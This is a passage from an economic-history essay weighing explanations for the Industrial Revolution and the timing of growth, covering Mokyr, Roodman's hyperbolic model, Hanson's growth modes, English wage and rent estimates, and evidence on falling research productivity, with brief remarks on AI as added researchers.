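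Joel Mokyr contrasts Europe with China, where a dissenter had no rival state to flee to. This part of his work is less satisfactory than the rest, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas*. China had already produced gunpowder, printing and the compass, which the English philosopher Francis Bacon thought had ushered in the modern world.

*Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), by Avner Greif, Mokyr and Guido Tabellini, tries to explain the difference between China and Europe by whom people cooperated with. In China people relied on clans, whose members shared an ancestor. Europeans formed corporations, such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns, in which unrelated people agreed on common rules. The medieval Church had helped to weaken large families by banning marriage between cousins, a ban that extended to sixth cousins by the eleventh century. Voth describes a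 likely effect on skill. A boy in a clan usually learned his trade from a relative, whereas a European boy could look for the best master who would take him, and a good master could choose among many boys.

This helps explain how strangers came to share knowledge, since a scientific society is an association of unrelated people. But guilds and universities were centuries old by 1760 and existed across Europe, so they do more to help explain why Europe differed from China than why cotton mills appeared in Lancashire.

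### The belief that methods can improve

Easy access to knowledge matters only if people want to use it. *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr, 2005) traces the Industrial Revolution to Bacon's argument, made in the early seventeenth century, that people should study nature in order to control it. Mokyr uses the name Industrial Enlightenment for the eighteenth-century movement that put this idea into practice through lectures, societies and books. The movement depended on a belief in progress. In England, religion did little to discourage that belief, because the established Church had come to see scientific discovery as evidence of God's wisdom.

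In *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, Mokyr (2020) uses patents to argue that beliefs mattered more than laws. England had a patent law from 1624, but he notes that the number of patents showed no trend until it surged in the middle of the eighteenth century. The Dutch granted 119 patents in the 1620s but very few in the eighteenth century. A law that people had barely used for over a century cannot explain the surge by itself. A stronger belief in improvement might explain it, but so might larger markets, which raised patenting in the American counties that gained a canal.

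McCloskey places the decisive change among ordinary people rather than scientists. In aristocratic societies, she argues, the powerful looked down on commerce, and most people needed a superior's permission to try anything new. The Dutch and then the British came to respect merchants and inventors and to accept what she calls "equality of permission", the liberal idea that anybody may "have a go" at a trade, a machine or a business.

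She argues mainly by elimination. Incomes have risen twenty- or thirtyfold since 1800, so the cause must have been new and large. She dismisses geography, common law and saving as too old, and railways, banking and education as too small. She also dismisses science, because Italy had it too.

Even if no single cause was large enough, several together could have been. Five causes that each doubled incomes would raise them 32-fold. The timing also fits McCloskey's explanation poorly. She writes that at first only a few theorists, such as Locke and Voltaire, held the liberal idea. Britain did not abolish slavery in the Caribbean or allow free imports of wheat until the nineteenth century. She does not explain how the theorists' ideas would have encouraged an illiterate weaver like Hargreaves in the 1760s.

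The historian Anton Howes offers a more direct explanation. He thinks inventors shared an attitude of improvement, a habit of looking for things to make better, and passed it on to people they met. This would help explain why Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, decided to design a power loom. If each generation of inventors inspired one and a half times its own number, 1,000 inventors would become about 5,000 in four generations without any population growth. This could account for part of the rise in the share of people looking for ideas, which Jones attributed to better rewards. But Howes's view is hard to prove because inventors also met through their work, so an inventor who knew others may have been inventing before meeting them.

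### Tests with books, subscribers and craftsmen

Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, made the first quantitative test of Mokyr's loop. He used about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles in this period averaged 55 words and served as summaries. With a language model trained on historical text, he compared the meaning of each title with earlier and later work in its field to measure how innovative it was. He also measured how much each title drew on the other kind of knowledge. For each period he then estimated

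β = percentage change in innovativeness ÷ percentage change in borrowing

once for technical titles that borrowed from science, and once for scientific titles that borrowed from technology. If β is 0.1, a title that borrows 10 percent more than others in the same field and year is 1 percent more innovative.

In the early seventeenth century the relationship was neutral or negative. Navigation manuals that borrowed from astronomy were, if anything, less original than other navigation manuals. The relationship gradually became less negative and first turned positive around 1740. Koschnick checked whether a change in writing style could be responsible. Borrowing from 14 unrelated fields, including poetry and drama, showed no such change, and the main results held after a language model rewrote every title in simpler words. University-educated authors borrowed more from other fields, as did fellows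 of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, and members of the Society of Arts, founded in 1754 to encourage inventions.

The date is the most impressive part of this result, since 1740 is shortly before the Industrial Revolution and Mokyr had proposed the eighteenth century long before anyone could test the idea. But a positive β does not mean that the loop could sustain itself, since in the formula above a burst of discoveries dies out when *a* and *b* are both 0.5. More talented authors may also have begun to read more widely, in which case borrowing was partly a sign of talent.

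It is harder to show from studies of language that belief in progress came before growth. Almelhem and colleagues (2023) examined 173,000 works printed between 1500 and 1900, as Voth reports. Scientific writing moved away from religious writing and became more optimistic about progress during the Enlightenment, and the change was greatest in practical works on science and politics. But English authors wrote most about progress in the 1840s and 1850s, when railways and factories gave them good reason to believe in it, so growth probably caused some of the belief.

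Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2015) compared French cities by their number of subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment. Cities with more subscribers for their size grew faster once French industry began to expand, and had adopted new technology faster by the 1840s. Ordinary literacy did not predict growth. This is good evidence that a small, well-informed group mattered more than average schooling. However, whatever attracted subscribers to these cities may also have attracted industry.

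The main evidence for craft skill is Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda's finding that textiles grew most in English counties with many mechanics. They measured skill by where people with advanced mechanical occupations in the 1851 census were born. Literacy and access to capital did not predict which counties industrialised. Voth calls the skill measure "clever but indirect". Most people in that census had grown up after the first cotton mills opened, so early mills may have trained mechanics as well as relied on them.

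Voth and his colleagues found a cleaner test in the Napoleonic Wars, when more than one in ten Englishmen of working age were away fighting. Threshing machines spread faster where naval recruitment had left farms short of men, as Allen's theory of expensive labour would predict. They also spread faster where there were more apprentices in mechanical trades, who presumably helped to build and repair the machines.

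Some of these skilled people made invention their profession. Walker Hanlon (2025) finds that professional engineers patented more than other inventors and worked on a wider range of technologies. A mill owner might solve one problem in his own mill, whereas an engineer designed for many clients and could use what he learned from one job on the next. John Smeaton, one of the first professional engineers, changed one component of a machine at a time, a method later engineers copied. Research effort can therefore grow as more people specialise in invention, even if the population does not grow.

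### Inventors who knew little science

Cotton spinning is the hardest case for Mokyr's view. The historian Donald Cardwell observed that the textile machines of the Industrial Revolution used nothing that would have puzzled Archimedes. George Stephenson, who built locomotives, and Henry Cort, who improved iron-making, had little or no formal training. According to Engelsberg Ideas, many historians of science attribute even the steam engine to tinkering. Watt and Boulton belonged to the Lunar Society, a scientific club in Birmingham, but research in local archives suggests that they were highly unusual, and most businessmen nearby seem to have treated science as entertainment.

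Mokyr concedes much of this and lists several of the untrained inventors himself. He replies that science and craft skill were complements, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them. Gas lighting depended on nearly two centuries of experiments with gases, but the industrial process began as an accidental by-product of distillation. He adds that inventors who knew little theory still used scientific methods, such as careful experiments and accurate measurement.

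This second reply could make the theory impossible to test, because if every careful craftsman counts as scientific, no inventor could be evidence against it. Voth similarly complains that earlier historians stretched the word "science" to cover any practical scheme for improvement. Koschnick's study partly avoids the problem because he sorted titles by field before measuring what they borrowed.

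Mokyr's strongest reply is that cotton machinery could start the Industrial Revolution without science but could not have kept growth going. Tinkerers would eventually have run out of improvements, as they had before. He also points out that wars and political collapse had ruined earlier economies for generations, but the disasters after 1914 did not lower the world's long-run growth by much. A method that thousands of people know and libraries keep is very hard to destroy, even in a war that destroys factories. The Tasmanians who lost their bone tools, by contrast, were few and had no writing.

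This defence limits what the theory explains. The theory accounts well for continued growth after about 1830, once chemistry and engineering had become more useful to industry, but it is much weaker at explaining why spinning changed in the 1760s. Markets, wages and the supply of good mechanics still explain that change better.

### Everyday habits

Voth doubts that historians can ever test the grander versions of the cultural view. Cultural traits come in bundles, so it is hard to separate the effects of individualism from those of small families, for example. The traits also change slowly, and their effects on the economy are usually indirect. Neighbouring countries share much of their culture, so ten European countries provide far less evidence than ten unrelated ones would.

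He thinks everyday culture is easier to test than elite ideas, because habits vary between places and sometimes have causes unrelated to industry. For instance, people worked longer hours in 1870 in regions whose soil suited labour-intensive crops, and industry did not determine the soil. He gives as much weight to discipline as to enlightenment. Armies, churches and schools taught obedience and punctuality, and factories enforced them. At Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, a worker who arrived 15 minutes late lost half a day's pay.

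These habits had large effects. Before the Industrial Revolution few English people worked more than 200 to 220 days a year for pay, but by the 1830s many worked up to 320. Going from 220 days to 320 adds 45 percent to a year's labour, so part of the rise in British incomes came from working more. A population can make this change only once, because the number of days in a year is fixed. Longer hours and stricter discipline therefore cannot explain two centuries of growth, although everyday culture may be easier to measure. Voth treats knowledge and discipline as complements, and acknowledges that studies of everyday habits are often only loosely connected to industrialisation.

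### What this implies for adding researchers

If Mokyr is right, progress never depended only on how many people were looking for ideas, since more alchemists would still not have made gold. AI researchers would avoid this problem because they would start with modern science, and they could make relevant knowledge in any field even easier to find. The Nobel committee thinks AI could strengthen the feedback between the two kinds of knowledge. In his lecture, Mokyr called AI a "fabulous" research assistant and cited a Google DeepMind system that had identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

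A crystal structure describes a material that can exist, but a factory still needs a method for making it. Suppose one round of the loop takes ten years, five for the science and five for building and testing the product. If AI completes the science in a day, the round still takes five years, so progress becomes twice as fast rather than ten times as fast. To go faster, AI would also have to shorten the building and testing.

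Mokyr is optimistic about science but worried about institutions. He said institutions usually adapted to new technology in the past, but slowly. He compared a sudden acceleration in technological change to the environmental shocks that cause mass extinctions.

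## Did growth speed up smoothly or break with the past, and when?

If more people produce more ideas, and ideas support more people, growth should have risen gradually over thousands of years. If Britain first needed new laws, a new culture or coal, growth should have stayed slow until that change came and risen soon afterwards. The timing could therefore help decide between these accounts, if the records are good enough to show when growth changed.

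### One curve for twelve thousand years

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tested the idea of smooth acceleration on estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to the whole period. Without its random part, the equation is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ

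Y is world output, s sets the general pace, and δ is a small allowance for things that wear out or that people forget. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is constant if B is 0, and a larger economy grows faster if B is above 0. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent (2^0.55 = 1.46).

Any B above 0 produces hyperbolic growth. If B is 0.55 and output takes 100 years to double, the next doubling takes 68 years, the one after that 47, and the next 32. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 316 years.

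Roodman also added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports twenty simulations starting from 10,000 BC. Growth took off by 3000 BC in one of them, but had not done so by AD 5000 in others. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 simulations. When he started from output in 2019 instead, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations, and the chance that it would never do so was about 1 in 10^69.

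Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the equation leaves out the time new inventions take to spread, and because resources may run out. When he added natural resources to a related model, output exploded and then collapsed as the resources ran down. He takes the equation's infinite result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

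The curve fits the Industrial Revolution less well than it fits the whole period. Roodman refitted the equation to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. He repeated the test for later dates, each time using all the earlier figures, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the equation were right, output would be that high at any three given dates in a row only about one time in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, even though he began with a model of smooth acceleration.

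### Guesswork in the early figures

Ben Garfinkel doubts that a long acceleration in growth preceded the nineteenth century. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), he traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's output figures have the same weakness. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied an estimate of 4 million people by an assumed income of $400 per person a year. For later dates before 1500, he filled gaps in the income figures by assuming that income rose with population.

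The apparent acceleration in population growth could come from an error in a single estimate. On Kremer's figures, which put world population at 170 million in the year 1, average growth roughly doubled after that date. If the population was really 255 million, growth barely changed, from 0.042 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.047 percent from then until 1600. If it was 340 million, growth slowed. The 255 million figure is 50 percent above Kremer's, well within the margin of 75 percent either way that Roodman cites for that date.

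Roodman checked whether such errors mattered by scaling all the early figures up or down together, the earliest by a factor of as much as 2.7. His exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. The test shows that a general bias in the ancient figures would change the exponent little, but it does not cover a large error at one date and a small one at the next.

The results also depend on the period chosen. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population figures up to 1700, he got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5, so he could not rule out constant growth. When Roodman started a million years ago instead of in 10,000 BC, the exponent hardly changed, but 98 percent of the simulated worlds never took off.

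Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent was 1, as in Kremer's model, when any exponent above 0 makes growth accelerate and eventually reach infinity. Garfinkel accepted the point, but his range for the years before 1700 includes both 0 and values close to Roodman's 0.55, so it doesn't settle whether growth was accelerating then. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the population account, because it alone predicts that growth was already accelerating before 1700, while the other accounts also predict faster growth after that date.

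Garfinkel suspects that the Industrial Revolution was a phase change, a shift from one kind of economy to another with its own pace of growth. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draught animals, while industrial societies had fossil fuels, organised research and widespread schooling. He finds it hard to believe that a single equation with fixed parameters describes both. He adds that in modern times bad government has held some countries back for decades, and that their growth surged once it was gone.

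The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration in a discussion of Garfinkel's work. He argued that the long list of differences between farming and industrial societies makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, and that historians often describe one change as leading to another. Christiano also pointed out that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best figures. But a phase change lasting three centuries would produce much the same pattern. Part of the early rise also came from a single event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which let the Old World feed more people.

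### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models history mathematically as a few separate periods, three in his preferred version. The economy grows at a constant rate within each period, and each rate is much faster than the one before.

| Growth mode | Years for world output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
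|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 |

In this picture, a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. It hardly affects the total until it becomes large, and then the whole economy grows at its pace. Hanson's curve missed the data by an average of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers, far more than a hyperbola needs, so we should expect it to fit more closely.

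The last date in the table is strange for a theory of distinct phases. To match the data, Hanson had to model the move from farming to industry as so gradual that industry did not overtake the older economy until 2020. The move from hunting to farming was much sharper. He suggests the difference arose because farming and hunting competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming released workers for factories, which supplied farms with better tools.

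Hanson's theory allows for growth to accelerate again. If a fourth mode were as much faster than industry as earlier modes were than their predecessors, world output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson (2000) revised the doubling time to days. The forecast rests on only three earlier transitions, and for one of them he had to use the growth of animal brains as the preceding mode. By the same method, the fourth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

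### Growth since about 1960

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by about half. Output growth held up better, but it did not keep rising as the economy expanded. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

That is well below what Roodman's curve requires. Without random shocks, his equation reaches infinity after roughly 1/(B × current growth rate) years. To reach infinity by 2047, the world economy would have needed to grow about 6.5 percent in 2019. At the actual rate of 3.7 percent, and with the same exponent, the date moves to about 2068. The results for all four of his test dates since 1990 were also low. He says it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

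The slowdown is stronger evidence against the curve than against the theory that people and ideas reinforce each other. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that the theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years, once it includes the fall in births. When richer families began to have fewer children, more output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore this feedback if firms spent the extra output on computers that did research.

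Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person grew steadily at about 1.7 percent a year. Jones's model can explain this if a rising share of workers in research made up for slower population growth. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the number of people no longer determined how fast income per person grew.

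Hanson's preferred version fits the slowdown no better than Roodman's. Its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or grows 11.6 percent a year, and world growth should by now be climbing towards that rate. An alternative version with a latest mode that doubles every 15 years comes closer. A single phase change fits best, because growth rose to a new level and then stopped rising. However, it is easier to fit, since it doesn't predict how fast growth should be in the new phase.

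Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, describes productivity as rising by equal steps rather than equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year, it grows 2 percent a year at first but only 1 percent by the time it reaches 200. Percentage growth therefore normally slows, and it speeds up only when the steps get larger. Philippon finds that the steps grew around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that equal steps fit productivity better than equal percentages across countries and periods. If they are right, growth sped up in distinct episodes, the first of which began more than a century before the cotton mills.

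### China under the Song

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese printed books, used gunpowder in war and steered ships by compass. China had roughly 100 million people around 1100, perhaps fifty times the population of England. By the 1790s it had about 300 million, but most historians think invention had slowed by then, and China did not industrialise until much later.

China's record is harder for the population account to explain than Britain's early lead. Differences between countries might explain why a small one overtook a large one, but this comparison is between two periods in the same country. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, China in the 1790s should have produced three times as many inventions a year as it did under the Song.

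Part of the answer may be that the Song boom was never the start of lasting growth. The historian Jack Goldstone calls such periods "efflorescences" and counts ancient Rome and the Dutch golden age among them. Bouscasse and colleagues show that booms of this kind are possible in a Malthusian economy because population responds so slowly to income. With land as important as it was in England before 1760, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would eventually double wages, and 6 percent would quadruple them. If productivity then stopped growing, wages would take several centuries to fall back. This explains how the Chinese could have been prosperous for so long without escaping the limits of scarce land, but not why a growing population produced fewer inventions.

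Defenders of the population account can also appeal to chance. The Mongols conquered the Song, and in Roodman's simulations such shocks can move takeoff by thousands of years, so one failed start does not contradict their account. But a theory that allows takeoff at almost any date between 3000 BC and AD 5000 explains very little about why it happened in the eighteenth century.

The best reply from defenders of the population account is that it concerns the world as a whole, not China alone. Printing, gunpowder and the compass all came into use in Europe, so Chinese inventors contributed to a stock of ideas that the British later used. Defenders still have to explain why Europeans did more with these ideas. Roodman notes that economists' measure of technology already includes institutions and culture, and that more people may try out more ways of organising a society. That could be true,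 but if every useful law or belief counts as an idea, the population account is no longer a rival to other explanations.

The population figures do little to settle the question. Christiano thinks China's figures fit continuous acceleration, allowing for a reasonable amount of noise, while Garfinkel thinks the best-grounded historical series is weak evidence against it. Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

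### England's productivity from wages and rents

England's records are good enough for a more precise test. Bouscasse and colleagues start from the wage equation given earlier, in which wages rise with productivity and fall as more people share the land. For small changes, it implies that

growth of productivity = growth of wages + α × growth of population

They need a value for α, the percentage by which wages rise when population falls 1 percent. The Black Death provides one because it killed people for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. Wages rose about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in population, so α is 0.7. If population later grows 10 percent and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen enough to offset the roughly 7 percent fall in wages that crowding alone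 would have caused.

Until about 1630, wages rose when population fell and dropped when it recovered. After that, both could rise at once. Bouscasse and colleagues calculated, for each decade between 1550 and 1800, the probability that productivity growth changed then, and found that 1600 was the most likely date. An early start is likely but far from certain, since they put the chance that growth changed before the Civil War of the 1640s at 59 percent, and before 1680 at 73 percent.

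They fixed the date of the second change at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated only how much growth differed before and after it. That estimate depends heavily on what else the model includes.

| Productivity growth, percent a decade | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
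| With capital, and land becoming less important | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The last row is their preferred estimate, and land rents are the main reason for it. If landowners and workers each receive what their contribution adds to output, then

total rent ÷ total wages = weight of land in production ÷ weight of labour

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Rents rose only modestly, even though more people and machines were using the same land. They would have risen much more if land had remained as important in production as before. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860, while labour's rose from 0.23 to 0.36. Because land mattered less, population growth held wages down less, so a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain why wages grew.

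On these estimates, most of the apparent jump in technology after 1810 came from the economy becoming less dependent on land. That supports the energy account, but the distinction between energy and technology is partly one of definition. The steam engine was also an invention, and the simpler versions of the model count the reduced dependence on land it brought as productivity growth. In the preferred version, the plausible ranges for productivity growth are 1 to 4 percent a decade before 1810 and 3 to 8 percent after it. These ranges overlap, so even the second acceleration may have been small.

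Gregory Clark calculated productivity differently, from wages, rents and the return on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the difference to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series, which creates a false fall of about 22 percent in the 1540s. Their own dates stay the same when they change the data in several ways. If they allow for people working more days a year, for instance, productivity growth becomes 3 percent a decade before 1810 and 6 percent after, but it still starts in 1600.

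### What a start before 1688 would mean

If English growth began around 1600, the Glorious Revolution did not start it. Bouscasse and colleagues also find no jump in growth after it. In the simplest version of their model, productivity grew 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810. Parliament may have helped growth continue, but this is a smaller role than North and Weingast's followers usually give it.

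Other institutional explanations are still possible. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded limits on the king. The timing fits, since merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Robert Allen describes a much slower change, in which royal courts gave ordinary farmers firmer rights to their land over several centuries. But productivity in this model is whatever the other variables leave unexplained, including the gains from trade and from exploiting colonies. The rise in productivity after 1600 could therefore reflect new markets as much as new methods of production.

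Some cultural explanations fit an early start. Printing spread across Europe after 1450, books became far cheaper, and literacy rose in England during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment came too late for the first acceleration and fits the second better. Bacon published his main works after 1600, and Koschnick finds that borrowing between science and technology was associated with more innovative work only from around 1740. Bouscasse and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which date a cultural theory predicts.

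The rise of coal fits an early start to productivity growth surprisingly well. Coal supplied about 11 percent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92 percent in 1850. Its use was already rising quickly when productivity began to grow, long before steam engines mattered, although people mostly burned it for heat. An early start also supports Allen's theory of expensive labour, which depends on growth in the seventeenth century having made English wages high by the eighteenth. Something else must then explain that earlier growth.

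The population account has trouble explaining why productivity growth began, but it fits the later acceleration. England had about as many people in 1300 as in 1630. If the number of inventions depended on the number of English people, productivity should have grown about as fast around 1300 as around 1630, yet Bouscasse and colleagues find no growth in the earlier period and put the upper limit at about 1 percent a decade. After 1740, population more than tripled and productivity growth rose roughly in proportion, from 2 to 5 percent a decade. Kremer's defenders can reply that the English used ideas from everywhere, and that the world had more people in 1600 than in 1300. World population figures imply productivity growth of only about 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is too little for the English records to distinguish from zero.

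### A gradual total made of sudden changes

In work published between 1982 and 1992, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised Britain's growth rates downwards, challenging historians' earlier view that national output took off suddenly in the late eighteenth century. The older estimates had given too much weight to cotton and other fast-growing trades, and too little to the many that had hardly changed.

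Slower growth after 1780 also means that Britain was richer beforehand than previously thought. If income per person was 100 in 1850 and had grown 1 percent a year since 1780, it would have started at about 50. With growth of half a percent a year, it would have started at about 71. As Bouscasse and colleagues point out, the revision therefore implies that substantial growth happened before the Industrial Revolution.

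The revision weakens any theory that needs the whole British economy to have changed within a few years. But it doesn't show that growth came from smooth feedback between people and ideas, because a sudden change in one trade can also make national growth rise gradually. Suppose 99 percent of output grows 0.5 percent a year, and a new machine abruptly raises growth in the remaining 1 percent to 10 percent a year. National growth is 0.6 percent at first, 1.05 percent after twenty years and 3.1 percent after forty. The total accelerates smoothly, although the cause was a single break at the beginning. National output can help to date the growth that each theory has to explain, but finding the break requires looking at particular trades and inventions.

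## What more researchers have achieved under different institutions

The timing of Britain's growth fits several explanations, partly because nobody in the eighteenth century counted inventors. Governments and companies counted researchers in the twentieth century, so economists can check whether progress speeds up when research effort rises. They can also compare countries that trained many scientists but had very different institutions.

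### Six times the researchers, the same growth

In Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of skilled research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this does not match the records of industrialised countries. Jones (2002) reported that the share of American workers in research and development (R&D) tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75 percent. The workforce also doubled, so the country had about six times as many researchers. According to Romer's model, growth should have risen from 2 percent a year to 12 percent, but it stayed near 2 percent.

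Romer had considered whether discoveries get harder, but in 1990 he saw no sign of it in recent history. Jones took the steady growth rate as evidence that they do, which led him to the semi-endogenous model described earlier, in which the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows.

Jones's objection rules out the simplest form of the claim that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. It doesn't show that the extra researchers achieved nothing, because growth might have fallen without them.

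### Chips, crops and medicines

National growth has many causes, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at particular industries as well. They calculated

research productivity = growth rate ÷ research effort

and estimated research effort by dividing R&D spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

| | Rate of progress | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
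| American productivity since the 1930s | flat or falling | 23-fold |
| Transistors per computer chip, 1971–2014 | steady at 35 percent a year | 18-fold |
| Yields of major American crops, 1969–2009 | steady at 1.5 percent a year | 6- to 24-fold |

Chips are the clearest case, because engineers agree on what counts as progress. By 2014 the industry needed 18 researchers to do what one had done in 1971. At the 2014 level of difficulty, the research staff of 1971 would have improved chips by only about 2 percent a year.

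In medicine, the decline in research productivity depends on how one counts research. For new drugs, productivity fell about 3.5 percent a year between 1970 and 2015. For cancer, Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life saved by better survival with the number of scientific publications, and found a decline of only 0.6 percent a year. When they counted only clinical trials, the decline was 5.7 percent a year.

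Böing and Hünermund (2023), in *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, found that research productivity fell 5.2 percent a year in Germany, which halves it in 13 years, and 23.8 percent a year in China, which halves it in three. The German figure is close to the American one. The Chinese figure is too large to reflect only the difficulty of discovery, since Chinese and German companies could draw on the same worldwide stock of ideas. More likely, Chinese R&D budgets grew faster than companies could spend them well.

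Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages, a dispute the OECD has reviewed. If crop yields rise by equal steps, as Philippon found for productivity, the formula above gives a decline even though plant breeders add as much grain each year as before. The objection changes what the decline means, but keeping percentage growth constant still requires hiring more breeders.

### Harder ideas, weaker organisation or less able recruits

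One explanation is that people made the easy discoveries first. Another, set out in an essay in Works in Progress, is that ideas are no harder to find but scientists have become worse at finding them. If a biologist used to spend five days a week in the laboratory and now spends two of them applying for grants, she does 40 percent less research. The formula would show the same fall if her experiments had become harder.

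Poor organisation can hardly explain the whole decline in research productivity. To account for the 18-fold fall in chips, engineers would have to waste 94 percent of their time compared with 1971, even though fierce competition gave their employers strong reason to prevent it. But poor organisation could explain part of the decline, especially in universities and public laboratories, where no competitor takes over if the work is slow.

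Changes in who became a researcher may explain a further part. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. If the most able people had already gone into research, expanding the profession meant hiring less able ones. They infer this largely from pay. For example, people who left research for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin were less able than average.

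If the share of workers in research triples while their average ability halves, effective research effort per worker in the whole economy rises only about 1.5-fold. Ekerdt and Wu point out that average ability will stop falling once the share stops rising. Allowing for this raises the long-run growth rate that Jones's model predicts by half a percentage point. But the decline in ability is too small to reconcile Romer's model with the evidence. Even if chip designers' average ability also halved, a ninefold fall in their research productivity would remain unexplained. Copies of an AI model would avoid this decline because they would all be equally able, though they might still duplicate one another's work.

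### Ideas that never reach the market

Bloom and his co-authors infer the output of ideas from growth, but growth can slow for other reasons. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who produce better seeds that farmers are too cautious to buy, so yields stagnate even though the research succeeded.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas by matching patents to census records of American companies from 1977 to 2021. It finds that companies now obtain more patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D than in the 1970s. The same is true of breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. At the start of the period, a company that increased its R&D by 10 percent obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, a company that did so obtained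 4.7 percent more. Patents per dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, but those companies account for a shrinking share of American patents.

Companies that added patents continued to grow faster, and the link between patents and growth did not weaken. The decline was in the part of companies' growth that patents did not predict.

These findings conflict with Jones's theory less than they seem. Suppose the world has 10,000 ideas and researchers find 1,000 a year, so the stock grows 10 percent. By the time there are 20,000 ideas, the same researchers still find 1,000 a year, but the stock grows only 5 percent. Each researcher finds as many ideas as before but contributes half as much to the growth rate. Fort and her co-authors accept that more patents a year need not mean a faster-growing stock, though they add that the stock of American patents did grow faster over the period.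 Even on their most favourable estimate, a company that doubles its R&D gets only about 39 percent more patents. They also acknowledge that many ideas are never patented, and those may have become harder to find.

If research is as productive as ever, something must be stopping it from raising output. *Asterisk* blames markets that no longer reward the best companies. Suppose one company produces 120 units per worker and its rival 80. If each employs half the workers, the average is 100. If the better company grows to employ three quarters of them, the average rises to 110 without any new ideas. But in recent decades, less productive American companies have gained market share. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), by Ando, Bessen and Wang, offers another explanation. In American manufacturing, R&D has become more profitable for the company that pays for it, but new products also make rivals'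 products obsolete sooner, so the country gains less than the company does.

People who hope that AI will speed up growth have more reason for optimism if ideas are getting harder to find than if companies are failing to use good ones. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that if the only problem is that each researcher finds less than before, the remedy is to add more researchers, and AI could supply them. If companies fail to use good ideas, more researchers will do little for national output. They could still produce a century of inventions in a decade, but the inventions would spread slowly. The dispute remains open, since economists have criticised the newer explanations too, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026).

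### German chemists in the United States

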